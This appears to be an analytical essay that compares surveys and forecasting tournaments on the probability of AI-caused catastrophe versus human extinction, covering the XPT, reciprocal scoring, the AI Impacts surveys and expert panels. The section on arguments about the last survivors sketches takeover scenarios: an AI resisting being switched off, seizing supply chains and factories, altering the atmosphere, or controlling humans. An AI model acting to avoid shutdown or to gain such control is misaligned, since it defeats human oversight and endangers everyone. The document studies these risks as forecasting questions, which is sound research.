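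Besiroglu's tables use an average that gives more weight to forecasters with better records, typically on hundreds of questions whose answers are now known. This is an advantage over the Oxford survey, which counted everyone equally. But Beard and colleagues doubt that such weighting works well for existential risk, because nobody can have a record of predicting unprecedented disasters.

### The 95% question since 2024

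The percentages that Metaculus displays on open questions are community predictions, which do not use this weighting, and they can be considerably higher. The 7.5% for October 2024 is therefore not evidence that forecasters had doubled their estimate since Besiroglu's 3.39% a year earlier. Community predictions can be compared with each other, though, and for the 95% question they have changed a great deal. News stories displayed beside the questions date most of these readings:

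| Date | Chance that an AI catastrophe kills 95% | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 65% | Not displayed |
| October 2024 | 68% | 226 |
| August 2025 | 22% | Not displayed |
| Late October 2025 | 30% | 304 |
| Undated, slightly later | 30% | 309 |

The last row is the newest reading, from Metaculus' page for the question. It is undated but includes five more forecasters than the reading from late October 2025.

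The fall from 68% to 22% took less than a year. Nobody had added a possible explanation to the page's list of key factors, and the fall could have happened without many people changing their minds. Between October 2024 and late October 2025, 78 people joined the question. If all of them answered 30% or less, an ordinary median would have dropped to 30% or below if about a third of the original 226 had also answered 30% or less. That is possible, because the mean in October 2024 was 60%, eight points below the median, which suggests that some forecasters had given very low answers.

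The other two questions changed less. By late October 2025, 413 people had answered Tamay's catastrophe question, with a median of 35%. The newest reading of the cause question by Metaculus, from 2026, is 25% from 468 forecasters. The table combines the newest readings, although they are from different dates, and compares them with October 2024:

| Estimate | October 2024 | Newest readings |
|---|---|---|
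| Catastrophe by 2100 | 30% | 35% |
| AI is the cause, given a catastrophe | 37% | 25% |
| 95% loss, given an AI catastrophe | 68% | 30% |
| **AI catastrophe by 2100** | **11%** | **9%** |
| **Near-extinction from AI** | **7.5%** | **2.6%** |

The estimate for an AI catastrophe fell by about a fifth, while the estimate for near-extinction fell by about two-thirds. If the answer to the 95% question had stayed at 68%, the near-extinction estimate would still be about 6%. The near-extinction estimate therefore fell mostly because forecasters now expect an AI catastrophe to be less deadly, and only partly because they think one is less likely.

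Forecasters still expect an AI catastrophe to be deadlier than others. On Metaculus, 196 forecasters put the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would cause a 95% loss of population at 5%. For a biological catastrophe, the forecast was 8% in September 2024 and 7% in the latest reading, from 2026, with 166 forecasters. Besiroglu's tables did not include the equivalent question for natural pandemics, which opened only in April 2024. An early forecast on that question was 1%, from 18 people.

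The 95% question matters because it separates AI from nuclear war, which has a similar chance of causing a catastrophe. In 2025, 272 Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that a catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to nuclear war. Combined with the 35% chance of any catastrophe, this gives nearly 8% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, close to the 9% for AI. But the chance of near-extinction from nuclear war is about 0.4%, compared with 2.6% for AI.

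## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked almost the same people about catastrophe and extinction, and offered them prizes for good arguments. On Metaculus, different groups answered the questions about catastrophe and near-extinction, and nobody had to defend an answer. The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Since 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, the summaries that list 80 superforecasters and 89 experts have the numbers swapped.

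### Four months of argument

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and one of the tournament's organizers, said in an interview that about 500 people applied to take part as experts and that research assistants then checked their backgrounds (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). AI had the most questions, so it also got the most experts. Karger called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who were willing to spend four months on the project and might not represent their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

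Self-selection could also have made both groups more moderate. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
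2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts worked together and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Every participant answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They had to explain their reasoning at every stage, and wrote more than 5 million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

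### Reciprocal scoring

The organizers set money aside to pay for accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. That would not work for 2100, because few people will make an effort now for a small payment in 78 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed that tournaments on such subjects should also measure how well forecasters predict each other's judgments. The XPT used a method of this kind, reciprocal scoring, for dates after 2030. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had described its basic form:

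1. Recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two groups that cannot see each other's answers.
2. Ask each forecaster to predict the median forecast of the other group.
3. Pay larger prizes to forecasters whose predictions are closer to that median.

If the other group consists of careful people, a forecaster's best guess at their median should be the same as the forecaster's best guess at the truth. Karger and colleagues expressed this as a formula for what a forecaster gains from an answer:

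U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is the forecast, θ is the true value and f̄ is the average of the other forecasts. The forecaster cares about the truth to the degree α, can win a prize whose size depends on π, and pays a cost C(e) for an effort of e. The best forecast is then a weighted average:

f = (α × expected θ + π × expected f̄) / (α + π)

If everyone's evidence is unbiased, the two expected values are equal, and the forecaster does best by reporting that value honestly. A larger prize also makes more research worthwhile.

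The method can fail if people coordinate on a lazy answer. For example, if three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century all enter zero without any research, they match each other perfectly and win. The paper's remedy is to include at least one person who is known to work hard, because the others can then match that person only by working hard too. Friends in different groups might also agree on their answers in advance. A forecaster might also ignore useful information that the other group is unlikely to have, but this is less of a problem in large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only about 0.5%.

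For extinction, the most doubtful assumption is that the evidence is unbiased. If superforecasters tend to underrate unprecedented events, or if experts exaggerate the dangers of their own field, reciprocal scoring will reward participants for predicting those errors.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 by asking 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, another competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw. Their median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, on a scale where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against real outcomes, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's full range of uncertainty.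 All the outcomes were less than four weeks away, so the experiment is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

Participants in the XPT gave their own forecasts, then predicted separately what superforecasters and experts would say. Only their predictions about the two groups affected the reciprocal score. The Institute's main results are the participants' own forecasts, so nobody could earn anything for the accuracy of the published figures for 2050 and 2100.

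### The AI forecasts

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with the Institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

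The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. For 2100, the experts' estimate was about 6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 8 times for extinction. For 2050, it was 7 times for catastrophe and 37 times for extinction. Compared with the superforecasters, the experts therefore thought both that AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe and that such a catastrophe was more likely to kill everyone.

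The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and the experts' was one in 5,000. The experts' median was 200 times higher, but both groups were nearly certain that AI would not kill everyone by then.

### Other causes

These are the superforecasters' medians for each cause by 2100. The pathogen figures come from the separate survey after the tournament.

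| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought that a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their ranking of the two extinction risks also depended on the date. They gave nuclear weapons a 0.001% chance of causing extinction by 2030, ten times their figure for AI. They gave AI a 0.03% chance of doing so by 2050, compared with 0.01% for nuclear weapons.

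The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. About ten nuclear experts took part, and their median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. But the median expert estimate for extinction from causes outside human control was 0.004%, almost identical to the superforecasters'. Karger noted that forecasters can start from data on asteroid impacts but have no such starting point for AI.

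The superforecasters' figures for separate causes of catastrophe add up to about 8%, close to their estimate of 9.05% for the total risk. Their figures for extinction add up to 0.47%, less than half their estimate of 1% for the total. Participants answered the question about the total separately, and the medians of separate questions need not add up. Some may also have included causes that are not in the table. The 0.38% for AI therefore does not mean that superforecasters attributed 38% of the total risk of extinction to AI.

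Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of nuclear and biological risk. They may have believed that the world is generally fragile, or expected AI to make nuclear and biological disasters more likely. Karger could not tell whether such beliefs were right or merely pessimistic.

### Assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070

Low estimates for extinction could simply reflect doubt that powerful AI will arrive soon. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labor, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. It also asked about transformative AI, defined as AI that coincides with world GDP in some year rising above 115% of its previous peak. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's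 tournament forecasts:

| Assumption and outcome | 78 superforecasters | 21 to 23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled, and the experts' tripled, when they assumed AGI by 2070. However, the wording of the questions may explain part of the increase. The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, while the later survey, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction without naming a cause. Superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100, without assuming AGI. If they read the later question as covering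 any cause, assuming AGI may have changed their estimate very little.

The median superforecaster gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100 even if AGI is developed, so doubts about when AGI would arrive were not the main reason for the low estimates of extinction risk. In the tournament itself, superforecasters expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2060, and experts expected one by 2046. The groups disagreed much more about the effects of such a system. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

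### Arguments about the last survivors

One team reported that the most common argument against extinction from AI was that killing all but 5,000 people is extremely difficult. People live all over the Earth, often in isolated places, and another team pointed out that the Sahara alone has 2 million inhabitants. An AI would have to find and kill such people deliberately, which would use a lot of resources.

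Several teams added that an AI would have no reason to exterminate remote populations, because an AI trying to avoid being switched off would be in conflict with governments and engineers, not with villagers in Papua New Guinea. One team compared these villagers to raccoons, which it said an AGI would not exterminate because they pose almost no threat to it.

Forecasters with low estimates also expected people to fight back. They thought the world's major military powers would probably try to stop an AI while it was trying to gain control of chip supply chains, mines and robot factories. One team noted that American forces operate around the world, underwater and to a limited extent in space.

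Participants with higher estimates replied that an AGI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet, so the difficulty of killing everyone with present technology is a poor guide. They also argued that extinction could be a side effect. An AI might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metals from corroding, cool the planet because computers run better at low temperatures, or convert the Earth's matter into computing hardware. Rival AI systems might also wipe out humans while fighting each other over the future.

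The argument about remote populations is convincing if the AI kills people because they are a threat. It fails if the AI changes the atmosphere, because villagers in Papua New Guinea breathe the same air as everyone else. The disagreement is then about whether an AI would want to change the Earth so drastically and could do so before 2100. One team doubted that it would want to, since space has far more resources. That is a reason for an AI to expand into space, but not to leave the Earth alone.

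Another argument for higher estimates was that a dangerous AI needs to succeed only once, and a single careless developer could build it. Small risks do add up. If the world built 100 powerful systems and each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10%. But this applies to catastrophe as much as to extinction, and it does not show that an AI that had killed a billion people would go on to kill the rest.

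One team thought AI systems would be more likely to control humans than destroy them, because humans could be a useful resource. Neither XPT question would count that outcome if fewer than 10% of people died.

### Few changed minds

In the first stage, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. It is unclear how much of the change came from persuasion. Karger suggested that news about work on AI safety could have reassured the experts, and 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

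The format may have made persuasion harder. Karger described exchanges in which an expert cited Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion made no further progress. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames.

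Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the main results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025). They suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will soon embarrass them. In support, they reported that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These participants also overestimated other people's long-term forecasts of AI risk.

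### The best reciprocal scorers

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The table compares the top fifth of reciprocal scorers in each group with the whole group, for 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe, top fifth | Catastrophe, everyone | Extinction, top fifth | Extinction, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.82% | 2.13% | 0.088% | 0.38% |
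| AI experts | 3% | 12% | 0.24% | 3% |

The top superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe was only slightly lower than other superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was less than a quarter of the others'. The top experts' estimate for extinction was below the median for all superforecasters.

These results favor low estimates if reciprocal scores indicate accuracy over the long term, but there are good reasons for doubt. The top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group whose members have often discussed forecasting together, so they may simply know how their colleagues think. People who worry about AI will also get low reciprocal scores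 if they assume that others share their worry, even if they are right about the risk.

### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

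Both groups had underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
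| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a separate set of forecasts and found that the medians were right or fairly close on four benchmarks and about 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which measures cybersecurity skills.

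The errors on AI progress are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the XPT's participants did, and superforecasters would need to change their dates more than experts would. Earlier dates would probably raise superforecasters' extinction estimates, but not by enough to close the gap, since they gave only 1% even when assuming AGI by 2070. None of the 38 questions tested whether an AI that could kill a tenth of humanity would also kill the last few thousand people. Forecasters who failed to foresee AI's abilities may also underestimate what it could do to remote populations, but the accuracy check cannot show this.

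The Institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants did not consistently give high or low estimates.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the answer will help show which group was better at judging the speed of AI progress. But if there is no AI catastrophe by 2030, that will reveal almost nothing about which group was right about the risk, because superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.99% chance and experts 99.65%. Someone who now trusts both groups equally should then put the chance that the superforecasters were right at 50.1%.

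## Do the surveys of 2023 to 2026 separate extinction from other disasters?

Most surveys since the XPT have either combined extinction with other outcomes or left it out. The most widely quoted one, run by the research organization AI Impacts in the fall of 2023, combined them. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported medians of 5% or 10% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because the question covered both outcomes, a researcher could answer 5% without expecting AI to kill anyone.

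### Three wordings from AI Impacts

AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the question. All three used the phrase about extinction or disempowerment, but they differed in the cause or the period:

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
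| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers set an upper limit on the estimates for extinction. A consistent respondent can't consider extinction more likely than "extinction or disempowerment", so the median for extinction alone should be somewhere between zero and 5% on the first wording.

Comparing the three versions does not narrow that range. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second version should have received lower answers than the first, but its median was twice as high. Since AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the wording probably caused most of the difference. Wording could therefore also explain a gap between one survey's figure for extinction and another's for extinction or disempowerment.

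Nearly all participants also answered a broader question. They assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad effects was 5% and the mean was 9%. This category could include disasters much milder than permanent disempowerment, yet its mean was lower than that of any of the three narrower questions. Grace and colleagues suggested that most of this probability was for extinction or similar disempowerment. They may be right, but the answers do not show how participants would have divided it between extinction and disempowerment.

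### How the result became a 5% chance of extinction

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all claimed, in one form or another, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out disempowerment, which the survey question also covered. Academic papers have done the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 14.4% from the third version as researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk" within 100 years.

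The survey's preprint describes the same estimates inconsistently. Its abstract refers to outcomes "as bad as human extinction", but a table caption calls the estimates the probability that AI causes human extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart kept the abstract's phrase in the journal version.

Some researchers objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, and told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This makes it especially hard to tell the two outcomes apart, because someone with no mechanism in mind has little basis for deciding whether humans would die or merely lose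 power.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that the 5% median was not the result of people worried about extinction volunteering in large numbers. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among participants who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This result is the most convincing, because people with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined to raise the estimate.

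Grace largely agreed with the critics about the combined outcome. She had chosen the wording to include scenarios that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. She acknowledged that this makes it unclear how much of the probability researchers gave is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the fraction is low. Some participants had mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about problems other than extinction. She accepted that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

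AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied on July 30, 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. The FAQ still described them as "coming soon" in June 2026.

Other researchers have reused the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that asked an audience a slightly altered version of the first question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The audience was self-selected, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. The audience's answers are as ambiguous as the researchers', and the ambiguity matters more when the median is this high, because the median for extinction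 alone could be almost anything up to that level.

### Researchers' greatest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticized AI Impacts for asking researchers to put probabilities on a catastrophe. In June and July 2024, they instead asked AI researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their final sample had 4,260 people, and 3,718 of them answered this question. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%.

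O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. The figure is good evidence of researchers' priorities, but it does not contradict the 5% median, because a researcher might give extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already causing harm. The 3% also covers existential risk as a whole, so it does not separate extinction from other outcomes either.

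The two teams also disagree about the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which Grace puts at 4% and O'Donovan and colleagues put at 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the survey and 4.3% are in the final sample. The 7.6% figure is the fairer comparison with AI Impacts' 15%, which counts everyone who entered an answer. In both surveys, the large majority of those invited did not reply.

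### Skeptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project had only 22 participants, but it asked them about several outcomes. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at the project's funder and by others in the effective altruism community. They worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with a median of 80 hours for skeptics and 31 for concerned participants. These are the median forecasts:

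| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Concerned estimate divided by skeptics' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

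The medians in the first row had hardly changed since the start of the project, when they were 0.10% and 25%. The Institute had chosen participants because they disagreed, so the gap does not show how divided forecasters are in general.

In the second row, the concerned group's estimate is 32 times the skeptics' instead of 167 times, but the gap in percentage points is wider. Including disasters with many survivors therefore brought the groups closer only in relative terms.

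The agreement in the third row is harder to interpret, because the Institute extended the period as well as adding other harms. The longer period probably explains much of the change. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. If the skeptics are right, most of the danger comes after 2100, and a forecast that stops there leaves it out. Separating the effect of the longer period from that of the other harms would require a forecast of extinction over the same 1,000 years.

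Some of the disagreement was specifically about extinction. The Institute lists four main causes of the gap, and one is whether it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill every living human. The others are how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, and how well society will respond.

### Fifty-nine AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of an invitation-only conference on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

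The question did not mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The guest list was also weighted toward people who already considered these risks serious, and one attendee complained that it overrepresented one group within the field.

The written comments reveal differences of opinion that answers to the combined question don't show. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another thought "full extinction is fairly hard" and expected most of the risk to come from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. A third disagreed, saying that humans who ceded control would probably also go extinct.

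Respondents also used different definitions of disempowerment. One did not count a future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species (which could be AIs) that kept many human values. Two people could therefore expect the same future and give different answers. The comments are evidence that some leaders consider extinction much less likely than 25%, but there are too few comments to estimate a median for extinction alone.

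### Experts on smaller disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly. From May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked about two sizes of AI disaster. The larger one was a catastrophe directly caused by AI, with the usual 10% threshold. Experts gave separate forecasts for slow AI progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their medians were:

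| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The Institute calculated AI's share of each expert's estimate of total risk, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

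The median expert gave the smaller disaster, one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a 62% chance by 2050. That is more than 12 times the median chance of a catastrophe by the same date, even assuming rapid AI progress. Some forecasters explained that smaller disasters would serve as warnings and lead governments to impose safeguards before 10% of humanity could die.

Superforecasters had been less worried than the experts in the XPT, but they gave the smaller disaster a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62%. Their low estimates for extinction therefore do not mean they expect AI to be safe. The general public gave the smaller disaster a 35% chance.

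The results that the Institute highlighted from this survey include no forecast of extinction. The most severe outcome they cover is the loss of at least 10% of the population. An expert who gave a 10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 might expect it to kill everyone or to leave billions of survivors.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports higher probabilities for outcomes that its experts called catastrophic, but most of these outcomes would be far smaller than extinction. In this MIT survey, a Delphi study with three rounds of answers, 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. For 18 of the risks, their mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was above 10% if organizations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks.

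A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or, according to MIT, the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The financial threshold is fairly low. Even with slow AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects people to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. At that rate, losses would total more than $100 billion within four years, although AI would cause only part of them.

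Noetel also gives results for a scenario with practical, cost-effective safety measures, in which five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. At least the last two could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. The study therefore does not estimate the risk of extinction, and its 10% figures should not be compared with the panel's 10% for a catastrophe by 2100.

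Two other surveys from 2026 do not separate extinction from other disasters either. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a staff member describes a question about humans losing control over AI and "causing a potential catastrophe", a phrase that does not specify a death toll. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People could hold that policy opinion because they fear extinction, unemployment or something else.

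### Which surveys ask a matched pair?

To measure how far estimates fall when the threshold rises to extinction, researchers need to ask the same people about extinction and a smaller disaster, with the same cause and deadline. The main results of the recent surveys do not include such a pair:

| Survey | Smaller disaster | Most severe outcome | Separate figure for extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
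| AI Impacts, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effects | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | Death of more than 60% of humanity | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | No |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | None | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Only in one comment |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Death of more than 10% of humanity | No |
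| Delphi study, 2026 | Lower levels of harm | More than a million deaths or comparable harm | No |

The 2023 project comes closest to separating them. Its definition of unrecoverable collapse is so strict that the combined outcome is not far from extinction, and the same 22 people also forecast the probability that 60% of humanity would die. But the groups were small, and the Institute had selected them for their opposing views. The XPT, from 2022, is still the best source for a larger group that answered separate questions about extinction and the loss of 10% of humanity. AI Impacts could provide a newer comparison by also asking its respondents how much of the probability they gave to extinction or disempowerment was for extinction alone.

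## How far can forecasts of such small probabilities be trusted?

In the XPT, superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance and AI experts gave it 3%. Nobody can check these figures against repeated outcomes, as meteorologists do with forecasts of rain. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each of 300 independent occasions, there is only a 5% chance that it never happens (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a forecaster who gave it 1% each time and never saw it happen should suspect that 1% was too high. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it. Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence that the risk has been low, because any generation that looks back will find that humanity has survived, however large the risk was.

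Catastrophes are somewhat easier to forecast than extinction. Forecasters can extrapolate from smaller disasters, and survivors of a catastrophe could count the dead and learn from their mistakes. To forecast extinction, forecasters must also estimate whether the last isolated groups would die, for which there is no human precedent.

Avital Morris, who wrote up the Forecasting Research Institute's plans for later tournaments, notes that experts and superforecasters in the XPT agreed on many short-range questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. The answers to the questions they agreed on can't settle who is right about 2100. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had recommended that participants first practice on simulated worlds, where they could make judgments below 1% and find out how accurate they were.

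### Incentives on scored platforms

Metaculus awards points for accuracy. One user commented, half-jokingly, that the best strategy on its question about extinction by 2100 is to enter the lowest possible probability, because that earns the most points if humanity survives, and nobody will care about the score if it doesn't.

A simple scoring rule shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose forecasters pay a penalty equal to the squared distance between their forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Metaculus uses a different rule, but the logic is the same.) A forecaster believes that the event has probability p, expects to survive it with probability s, and cares about the score only if alive. The forecast with the smallest expected penalty is then:

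q = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

If survival is certain, q equals p and honesty is the best policy. These invented examples assume that the forecaster is as likely to survive as anyone else:

| Event | Honest forecast | Chance of surviving it | Best forecast for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills 10% | 10% | 90% | 9.1% |
| Near-extinction that kills 95% | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Extinction | 1% | 0% | 0% |

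A purely selfish forecaster would therefore hardly change the forecast for catastrophe but would cut the one for near-extinction by 95%.

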